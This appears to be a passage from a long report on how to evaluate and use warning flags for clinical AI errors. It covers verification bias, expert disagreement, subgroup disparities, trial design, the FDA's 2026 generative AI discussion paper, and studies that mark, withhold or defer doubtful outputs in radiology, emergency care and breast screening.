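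### Errors that nobody looks for

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. The flag marks 1,000 outputs, and 300 of these are wrong. If the hospital checks only the flagged outputs, it finds 300 errors, all flagged, and concludes that the flag catches 100% of errors. The real figure is 60%, because the 9,000 unchecked outputs contain another 200 errors. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

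Routine care creates the same bias unintentionally. Radiologists who see a warning look again and correct the report, but when a bleed is missed and no warning appears, the error may be found only if the patient returns. A hospital that judges a flag by corrected reports will therefore overestimate the share of errors it catches.

The remedy is to have experts audit a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If they check 900 of the 9,000, they should find about 20 errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 200 missed errors, which puts the flag's sensitivity at 60%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 errors, and the plausible range is about 49% to 71%. An audit of only 90 outputs would have a 13% chance of finding no errors, in which case the flag would again appear to catch every error.

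The audit can sample more heavily from outputs where errors are more likely, such as those just short of the flag's cut-off, if the analysis corrects for the unequal chances of selection. Every unflagged output still needs some chance of selection, or the audit could miss confident errors like those in the endoscopy study. The experts shouldn't know which outputs had flags, because they might look harder for errors in those.

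### Who decides what counts as an error

All of these calculations assume that someone can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), of the FDA's device centre, write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* that assessment requires a comprehensive understanding of the clinical task. A later scan or an operation might show whether the reading of a scan was right. There may be no single correct treatment plan or summary, and clinicians often disagree, as they did in the VeriFact study of hospital summaries.

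Mistakes in the reference answers distort the results most when the primary model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 1,000 outputs, and the experts mistakenly mark 20 of its correct outputs as wrong. That makes 30 recorded errors. A perfect flag would catch only the 10 real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 33%.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it suggests two standards for judging outputs that have no single correct answer: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and the performance of a median clinician in practice. An output that an ordinary doctor might have written could still fall short of the panel's consensus, so a flag on it would be correct by the panel standard but a false alarm by the median-clinician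 standard.

The paper also says that the people who judge outputs should be independent of the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, and that the same applies to a language model acting as judge. But independence doesn't make a judge accurate. The main AI judge in *IatroBench* missed most of the harmful omissions. A study that relied on such a judge would count answers with these omissions as correct and any flags on them as false alarms.

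Researchers can handle disagreement among experts by having several of them review each case without seeing the AI's output, then reporting clear errors separately from outputs on which the experts were split. A flag on a split case is hard to call a false alarm, since the clinician arguably should look again.

### Another hospital and a later year

Researchers testing a flag at a new hospital should first keep its original cut-off, because a hospital that installs the flag as delivered will use that cut-off. They can then choose a new cut-off from some local cases and test it on others to see how the flag performs after local adjustment. TRUECAM was tested on a second collection only after local calibration, so that test doesn't show how the system would perform without it.

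A cut-off chosen at one hospital can fail at another even when the model still ranks cases well, as happened with the chest X-ray network that missed nearly all oedema at Stanford. A cut-off on a flag's score could fail in the same way, and might then produce almost no flags or far too many.

Similar problems arise over time, and software updates add to them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device may change because its maker updates it or because another company changes the underlying model. An error predictor that learned from the old version's mistakes may be of little use in predicting the new version's. Even if the flag works as before, an update that fixes the easily detected errors leaves the ones that are harder to detect.

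Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. This should detect a change in the model, but because the test cases are fixed, it can't detect a change in the hospital's patients or scanners. The hospital needs a continuing audit of fresh cases to detect those.

### Unequal performance across patient groups

A flag can improve the average while leaving one group of patients no better off. In this invented example, the primary model is already less accurate for group B.

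| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Errors before flagging | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Outputs flagged | 150 | 20 |
| Errors flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Errors among unflagged outputs | 30 of 750 (4%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

Across both groups, the error rate falls from 12% for all outputs to 6.5% for unflagged ones. But the flag catches 67% of errors in group A and only 20% in group B, so the gap between the groups' error rates grows from 20 percentage points for all outputs to 26 for unflagged ones. A clinician who trusts unflagged outputs equally for all patients would make a disproportionate share of the remaining mistakes on patients in group B.

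In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) used five image and text datasets to test models that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstention raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and accuracy for some groups fell as the models abstained more.

Misleading shortcuts can produce this result. In the chest X-rays from one of the five collections, fluid around the lungs tended to appear together with a support device, such as a tube. A model can learn to treat the device as a sign of fluid. For patients who have fluid but no device, it may then give wrong answers with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence. Abstaining on low confidence removes the correct answers and keeps the errors. When the team trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining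 improved accuracy in every group.

Later medical evidence is more limited but consistent with this. Fang and colleagues suspect that the head-CT check's differences by gender, age and race arose because the training data contained too few patients from some groups, or because the training and test populations didn't match. Lechuga López's study of intensive-care patients found a related problem, that abstention could worsen performance for rare conditions.

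A separate cut-off for each group may not help. In the example, the flag does no better than chance in group B, so a lower cut-off would only send more of those patients for extra checks and perhaps delay their care. A more accurate primary model or a score that works for group B would be a better fix. A hospital can't detect the problem if its files lack the patient's age or sex, as most of the Hanoi X-ray files did.

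### Silent trials

A hospital can first run a flag on live cases without showing the results to the clinicians giving care. This *silent trial* tests the flag on current patients, including cases with missing data or unusual scans that researchers may have removed from older datasets. It also shows how many flags would appear each day and whether they would arrive before the clinician signs the report.

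These trials can take a long time. A hospital that runs 50 head CTs a day with a tool that is wrong on 5% of them would take a little over three months to collect 246 errors. With an error rate of 1%, collecting that many would take about 16 months.

If clinicians already use the primary model, their reports are a poor standard for judging it. Suppose the model misses a bleed, and the radiologist trusts it and reports "no bleed". A study that compares the model's output with the report will count the output as correct. If the hidden flag marked that scan, the study will count a false alarm, even though the flag caught the kind of error it is meant to catch. Experts who haven't seen the model's output therefore need to reread at least a sample of the scans.

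A silent trial can't show whether clinicians notice a flag, believe it or change their decisions.

### Comparing care with and without the flag

A trial to test whether a flag improves care should use the same primary model in both arms and show the flag in only one. A trial that compares AI plus a flag with no AI can't separate the flag's effect from the model's.

A trial of a flag needs many cases because clinicians' final decisions are rarely wrong. Suppose clinicians using the AI make a wrong decision on 2% of cases without the flag and 1.5% with it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 10,800 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

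Randomising individual cases would be simple, but it creates a problem. Clinicians would see flags on some of their doubtful cases and not on others, so the absence of a flag would tell them less than it would in ordinary use. The trial could then miss the harm from clinicians relaxing too much when no flag appears. Randomising whole clinicians or departments avoids this but requires more cases, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. The number of cases must grow by a factor of

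1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With 200 cases each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 3, and the trial grows from 21,600 cases to roughly 65,000.

A smaller trial calculates the flag for every case but randomises only the marked ones, showing the warning for half of them. If the flag marks 10% of outputs and all the benefit comes from these, the same overall improvement could mean that errors on marked cases fall from 8% to 3%. The trial would then need only about 650 marked cases, out of some 6,500 in total. It can measure the effect of seeing a warning but not false reassurance, because clinicians handle unmarked cases the same way throughout.

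Trials should report final errors separately for flagged and unflagged outputs, along with reading time and extra tests. A flag might prevent ten errors on the outputs it marks and cause five on the others, but a single total would show only a net reduction of five.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

US regulators have started to consider what evidence to ask for, at least for generative AI. At the FDA's first advisory committee meeting on generative AI, in November 2024, members wanted companies' submissions to include uncertainty estimates, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

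The FDA's paper, released on 18 August 2026, proposes judging a function's risk by how independently the function acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Before a device reaches the market, its maker would test it on a range of skills, roughly as examiners test doctors, and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, lists ten elements for the first stage. One covers calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral, and treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Others cover repeated runs and rewordings of the same question, performance across patient groups, and communication, including the risk of automation bias.

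If a test penalised only false confidence, a device could score well by expressing doubt about everything. The paper partly prevents this by also counting excessive refusals as a failure, under a separate element on staying within the device's scope. But a device could pass both tests and still express doubt about correct answers while sounding confident about incorrect ones. Flag sensitivity and flag precision would measure this directly.

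The paper describes five approaches for the second stage, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column applies them to flags.

| Approach | What happens | What it could show about a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device runs on real inputs from past patients | Whether the flag finds errors in past cases |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live workflow, with its outputs hidden from care | How often flags appear and which errors they catch in current patients |
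| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Whether the device expresses doubt at the right point in a conversation |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge outputs on real cases, with or without blinding | Whether flagged outputs were wrong and unflagged ones right |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow the device's use in new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Whether decisions improve, if one arm works without the flag |

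A maker might not always have to reach the last row of the table, because the FDA says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The FDA also says that some of these studies may not have the statistical power of traditional effectiveness trials, and it asks how makers should set sample sizes. For a flag, they would do better to start from the number of errors than the number of patients.

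FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for evidence in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could be months or years away and that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

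The paper's scope is also narrow, as it does not cover the conventional imaging tools already in hospitals, such as the head-CT software that Stanford checked. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative ones. Innolitics counts a language-model product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as generative, although it describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

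### Evidence before sale or monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether software agents could do part of this work.

The public consultation closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk assessment but asks for refinements, and warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

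Innolitics strongly favours the trade, because a study before sale tests one version on one population, and monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the change would save companies money, so the consultancy and its clients have an interest in it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but "that's not always happening".

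Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence depends largely on how many outputs are reviewed. If clinicians review 100 randomly chosen outputs a month from a model that is wrong on 1% of them, they will find about one error a month. At that rate, they would need more than 20 years to estimate the flag's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Pooling results from many hospitals would shorten this a lot, but only if the hospitals use the same version of the device and the same definition of an error. Software agents could review far more outputs, but they may make the same mistakes as the primary model.

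In a Stanford policy brief of May 2026, Fang and colleagues go further than the FDA's questions and urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. They suggest that an independent body might oversee the monitoring, since vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. For radiology, they propose the American College of Radiology, which has begun developing an accreditation process for AI and could make real-time monitoring part of it.

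There is a good case for making vendors share the work. Hospitals differ widely in what they can afford, and in an earlier FDA consultation the American Hospital Association asked the agency to address infrastructure and resource barriers, as 24x7 reports. But the head-CT check that the brief presents as a model for such monitoring is its authors' own work. Agreement between models is easy to track because it needs no labels, but it gives no warning when all the models make the same mistake. An accreditation rule should therefore also require experts to check a random sample of the outputs on which every model agrees.

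## Do clinicians decide better when doubtful outputs are marked, withheld or passed on?

When a tool detects that a head-CT output is doubtful, the software can mark the output with a warning, withhold it so that the radiologist decides without it, or pass the scan to another reader.

Experiments on marking doubtful outputs have mostly used lay people, or displays that gave no real information about the model's errors. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, withholding wrong predictions prevented many unnecessary treatments, but the clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they had without AI. Passing cases on has the most evidence from real patients, but nearly all of it comes from breast screening, where the trials tested whole screening systems rather than this step alone.

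### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

A warning is useful only if clinicians would otherwise follow wrong outputs, and they often do. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, a University of Michigan team showed clinicians a deliberately flawed model that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Some also saw an explanation highlighting the body fat that the model had used. Their diagnostic accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points below baseline, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A flag marks an output as probably wrong, so clinicians don't have to work that out from an explanation.

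Clinicians also ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes both problems, misuse and disuse, as barriers to AI second opinions in diagnosis. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), measured both in 223 German dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

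| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

Average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. Dermatologists who always copied the AI would have scored 79%. Accuracy rose by 3 points when the AI was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong.

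Dermatologists abandoned a correct answer after wrong AI advice 82 times, or in 1.5% of all decisions. A perfect warning could have prevented at most those 82 errors. It might also have prompted a second look in the 546 cases where both the dermatologist and the AI were wrong, but it wouldn't have supplied the right answer. Dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, so in a setting like this, marking reliable outputs could prevent far more errors than marking doubtful ones.

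This probably overstates how stubborn doctors are. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which makes people less likely to change their minds. The scoring also counted any final rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, even if the dermatologist had moved towards the right answer.

### Marking an output with its confidence

The dermatologists also saw a form of confidence score, such as 83% malignant. The researchers placed each AI rating 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale and chose the exact distance at random. A rating of 84% was therefore no more likely to be right than one of 76%, so the experiment can't show whether a confidence score helps when it tracks accuracy.

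The benefit of displaying a confidence score seems to depend on how well calibrated the score is. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites studies in which confidence scores helped people decide when to rely on AI, provided the scores were well calibrated. But Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that little research has compared how good and bad calibration affect users.

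#### Asking physicians to judge the AI's reliability

A simpler approach is to ask clinicians to consider reliability themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories collected by AI Monshin, a questionnaire program, along with the program's list of ten possible diagnoses for each. They had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases.

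For each case, half of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. The study's term for this was "trust calibration", but the question gave them no information about the program's reliability. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and with ten physicians per group, the result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 4 percentage points to a harm of about 13.

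Their answers to the extra question are more informative. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, the physicians recognised this in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100. Their own diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time when they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they hadn't. A physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily check whether it is on a list, so this gap doesn't prove that judging the AI better would improve diagnosis. But the 64 judgements in which physicians failed to notice that the diagnosis was missing suggest that clinicians need a signal from outside their own reading of the case.

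#### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical journal article, recommends that clinical tools show the model's record on past cases like the current one, based on a controlled study with 272 participants. The article reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confidently wrong.

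The participants were not clinicians. The experiment appears to be the one that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, describe, which has the same number of participants and several of the same researchers. They recruited American adults online and asked them to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, from details in a table. One group worked alone and the other four saw an AI's guess:

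- with nothing else
- after an explanation that the AI was 80% accurate
- with the AI's confidence in that guess
- with the AI's accuracy for similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

Behzad and colleagues found similar people by training an error predictor on the AI's past guesses. The predictor was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. People who ended up on the same branch counted as similar, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about people on that branch. A clinician might similarly see "right on 70% of past scans with heavy calcification".

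The tree distinguished right guesses from wrong ones with only 66% accuracy on balanced data. Behzad and colleagues also arranged for four of the AI's eight errors in the main task to come with a reassuring figure, so a person who relied on the display alone would have had no warning of them.

The two accounts of the findings don't fully agree. In 2025 the researchers reported that any information about the AI's performance improved results compared with no feedback, but the 2026 article says that information about its overall accuracy didn't help. Both accounts favour information about similar cases, although the 2025 account describes its advantage over ordinary confidence scores as slight.

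Another obstacle to applying this in medicine is that participants learned the right answer after every guess, including in ten practice rounds, so they could quickly find out which figures to trust. The 2026 article suggests that people learned through exposure, since they made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. A radiologist, however, may wait weeks to learn whether a reading was right, and often never finds out.

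### Reassurance from the absence of a warning

Once a hospital marks doubtful outputs, clinicians may treat the unmarked ones as safe. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on four numbers. Let s be the flag's sensitivity and c the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct. Let v be the share of errors they would correct if the tool had no flags, and w the share of unflagged errors they correct once it has them. Flags reduce the number of uncorrected errors if

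s × c + (1 − s) × w > v

Suppose clinicians correct half of all errors without flags and 90% of flagged ones. The strict rule for the Stanford head-CT check would catch about 27% of the product's errors when 5% of patients have a bleed. If clinicians stay equally careful with unflagged outputs, the share of errors they correct rises from 50% to 61%. If they correct fewer than about 35% of unflagged errors, they correct fewer errors overall than they would without flags. A flag that caught 77% of errors would keep the overall share above 50% even if clinicians stopped checking unflagged outputs entirely, but it would produce many more warnings.

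Direct measurements of w for AI flags are hard to find, but older computer-aided detection programs, which mark suspicious areas on mammograms, offer a close comparison. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, found that readers using such a program detected fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers working without it. Those marks pointed to possible disease rather than possible software errors, so the size of the effect may differ, but the finding is still a good reason to think that w will be lower than v.

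A label such as the head-CT check's "increased confidence" could lower w further, because it gives the clinician an explicit reason to check less.

### Withholding outputs: auditor models

Hiding a doubtful output prevents clinicians from following it, but the software first needs a way to decide which outputs to hide. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the *auditor*, to predict whether the primary model's output was likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and used that prediction to decide whether to show the output. One auditor was a logistic regression whose inputs were the primary model's predicted risk, its uncertainty and the clinician's own decision.

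Brown and colleagues tested auditors on emergency-department records from Vanderbilt in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. For triage, the model predicted death or admission to intensive care. For discharge, it predicted whether a patient would come back within 30 days. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but no clinician ever saw the model's predictions. Instead, the researchers simulated their responses with two rules:

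1. If the patient is elderly, takes many medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint, the clinician always accepts the prediction. Otherwise the clinician accepts it 20% of the time.
2. The clinician changes a decision only if the model predicts a worse outcome than the clinician expected.

The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement. The last column uses whichever of three auditing methods did best.

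| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |

Clinicians decided better when doubtful outputs were withheld than when everything was shown only for discharge, where the model was worse than the clinicians. Most of that improvement came from removing bad advice. In Nashville, clinicians did 0.009 better with the auditor than with no AI, and in Boston they did better without AI. For triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, hiding some of its predictions lost much of its benefit. A hospital would need to know whether its model outperforms its staff before choosing between withholding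 outputs and showing them all.

These results depend on how closely real clinicians resemble the simulated ones. The first rule makes simulated clinicians accept every alarming prediction for older or complex patients, while the dermatologists accepted only 10% of the correct advice that contradicted them. If real emergency physicians are equally reluctant, bad predictions do less damage and an auditor has less harm to prevent. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and got largely consistent results, but they didn't report varying the 100% rate.

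The auditors also learned from the model's predictions on its own training data. A model usually makes fewer and different errors on cases it has already seen, so an auditor trained on its predictions for new cases might do better.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the simulation, which assumes that a clinician who sees no prediction decides exactly as if the hospital had no AI. They warn that clinicians might start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or might learn that the software hides its bad predictions and trust the visible ones too much. If the model then got worse and nobody updated the auditor, clinicians would be trusting errors that the auditor no longer caught.

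### Withholding outputs from real clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three in four were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), then chose treatments.

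Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the software scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the software abstain on conditions where it did badly. They used the known answers to choose when it would abstain. Across the study's 45 patients, they withheld 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10% and left 107 visible, with an average accuracy of 91%.

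The results below cover only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong. "Missed" means the share of patients with a condition whom clinicians did not diagnose with it or treat for it. "Unnecessary" means the share of patients without the condition whom clinicians diagnosed with it or treated for it.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
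| Correct treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary diagnosis | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions recovered most of the accuracy lost in diagnosis, but only 5 of the 12 percentage points lost in treatment. Nearly all of the benefit came from fewer unnecessary diagnoses and treatments. Among patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed it about equally often whether the wrong prediction was hidden or shown, and about ten percentage points more often than with no AI. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not.

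Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the condition. Giving a few unneeded antibiotics may be worthwhile if it means catching pneumonia, so a tool that reduces overtreatment but leaves more pneumonia untreated could do net harm. If the treatment is a drug with dangerous side effects, the same tradeoff might do net good.

Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste in the later cases could explain some of the rise in missed treatments with AI. That rise was almost the same in both AI groups. The comparison between these two groups is stronger than the comparison with no AI, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It shows a clear drop in overtreatment but no reduction in missed treatments.

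Showing wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 6 among physicians. Withholding the predictions brought accuracy to 66% in the first group and 63% among physicians. The study was too small to test these differences statistically.

#### What a real detector would change

About 90% of the hidden predictions in this experiment were wrong. Few real detectors are that precise, and a hospital using one would also hide many correct predictions. The results allow a rough calculation of what that would cost. Hiding a wrong prediction raised diagnostic accuracy by 8 points, from 56% to 64%. Suppose seeing a correct prediction raises it by 4 points, so hiding one loses 4. If p is the share of hidden predictions that are wrong, withholding helps only when

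8p > 4(1 − p)

so p must be above one-third. With a loss of 8 points for each hidden correct prediction, p would have to be above one-half. The any-disagreement rule for head CTs had a precision of 35%, close to the lower of these limits, although the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

A detector that relied on uncertainty scores like those that Lechuga López tested in intensive care could also withhold useful predictions about rare conditions while still showing incorrect predictions with low scores.

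### Does "no prediction" influence the clinician?

Clinicians could read an abstention as a sign that the condition is absent. To try to prevent this, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians in the withholding group confirm before starting that the software "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it abstains. Missed treatments still rose, so an instruction at the start may not be enough, although the researchers can't be sure that everyone remembered or fully understood it.

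The researchers suggest two other explanations. The software often abstained on one condition while showing scores for the other two. If a patient's heart-failure score is 90 and the pneumonia score is blank, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may settle on it alone even though many patients have both. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the software abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17). The researchers speculate that this perceived difficulty pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The difference in ratings is small, so this explanation seems weaker than the first.

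The effect of the lopsided display is easier to test. The software could have hidden all three scores for the 23 patients with at least one bad prediction. That would have removed the influence of the scores left visible, but it would also have hidden 41 other predictions, most of them correct, along with the 28 bad ones.

Telling people that the AI has abstained can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues found that people looking for animals in wildlife photographs did better when told that the AI had deferred to them, as long as they didn't also see its doubtful prediction. Each image had a single yes-or-no answer, so no other predictions remained on the screen to distract them. Withholding an output is therefore probably more promising for a head-CT tool that gives only one than for a tool that lists several diagnoses.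 COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label for sepsis also replaces a single output.

### Passing the case to someone else

If the software passes a case to the clinician who was going to decide anyway, it has only withheld its output. Passing a case on does more than that when the case goes to a better-qualified reader, or when the software would otherwise have handled it without a full human reading.

A simple rule would pass on every case where the model is uncertain. But a model can be uncertain about cases that clinicians also get wrong. *Learned deferral* uses the record of both:

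1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's decision made without AI, and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Divide the cases into groups by score, and count the model's and the clinicians' errors in each group.
3. For each group, choose whichever made fewer errors.
4. When a new case arrives, look up its score. Use the model's answer if the model did better in that group, and otherwise pass the case to a clinician.

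This invented example has 1,000 cases, with a higher score meaning that disease is more likely.

| Model's score | Cases | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 600 | 3 | 12 | Model |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 200 | 30 | 16 | Clinician |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 100 | 35 | 40 | Model |
| 0.7 to 1 | 100 | 4 | 9 | Model |

The model alone would make 72 errors, and clinicians alone would make 77. The combined rule would make 58 (3 + 16 + 35 + 4), with clinicians reading 200 cases. A rule that passed both middle groups to clinicians because the model was uncertain would make 63 errors, and clinicians would have to read 300 cases.

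The third group also shows a limit of the method. Neither the model nor the clinicians are reliable there, so making five fewer errors would hardly justify leaving those 100 cases to the model. A second scan or a specialist would be better, but the rule can't recommend either unless the record includes them. A hospital would also want to count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, which could change who decides in some groups.

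#### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known version of this method, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC needs only the model's scores, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose design is secret. On past mammograms from the UK, where two radiologists normally read every scan and a third may settle disagreements, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

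These results were calculated from past decisions, which the radiologists made while reading the full mix of scans, the great majority of them normal. After deployment, they would see only the cases passed to them. A larger share of those scans would be difficult, and a message would say that the software had deferred. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that the message alone may change the radiologists' decisions. If it does, the data used to train the rule would no longer reflect how they decide, and the hospital would need to collect new data.

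The record also combines decisions from many clinicians. A trainee and a breast specialist may differ most in accuracy on the scans that the software passes on, so a rule based on their average accuracy could send a case to a clinician who is less accurate on it than the model.

### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler division of work in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their software classified mammograms as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high, and referred the rest to a radiologist. On mammograms from German screening sites that had not been used in development, the software alone did worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. Combining the two raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with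 the radiologist alone, and the software handled 63% of the scans. A model that is worse than clinicians overall can therefore still be useful if its confidence scores identify the cases it handles well. Like CoDoC's, these figures came from a simulation on past cases.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this approach in practice, covering 463,094 women at 12 German sites. The software marked clearly unsuspicious scans as normal and left uncertain ones unmarked. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists still read every scan, so the software directed attention to the uncertain cases without making final decisions on the others.

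Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar share of women for further tests. The safety net appeared on 3,959 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 warnings. But radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, and the researchers can't rule out that this affected the result, even after adjusting for differences between the groups. They also had no data yet on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so they couldn't tell how many cancers radiologists had missed partly because of the "normal" label.

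The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening with two readers or screening in which AI software assigned one radiologist to scans with a low or intermediate risk score and two to those with the highest score. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the reduced reading did not seem to leave more cancers undetected.

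MASAI is the best evidence that software can safely decide which cases get more human attention. It is weaker evidence about doubtful outputs, because the software ranked scans by the risk of cancer, and the model may be right about a scan with a high score. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of showing them this information from the effect of sending cases to more readers. Neither programme compared the same software with and without a rule for passing on uncertain cases.

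### The patient's values

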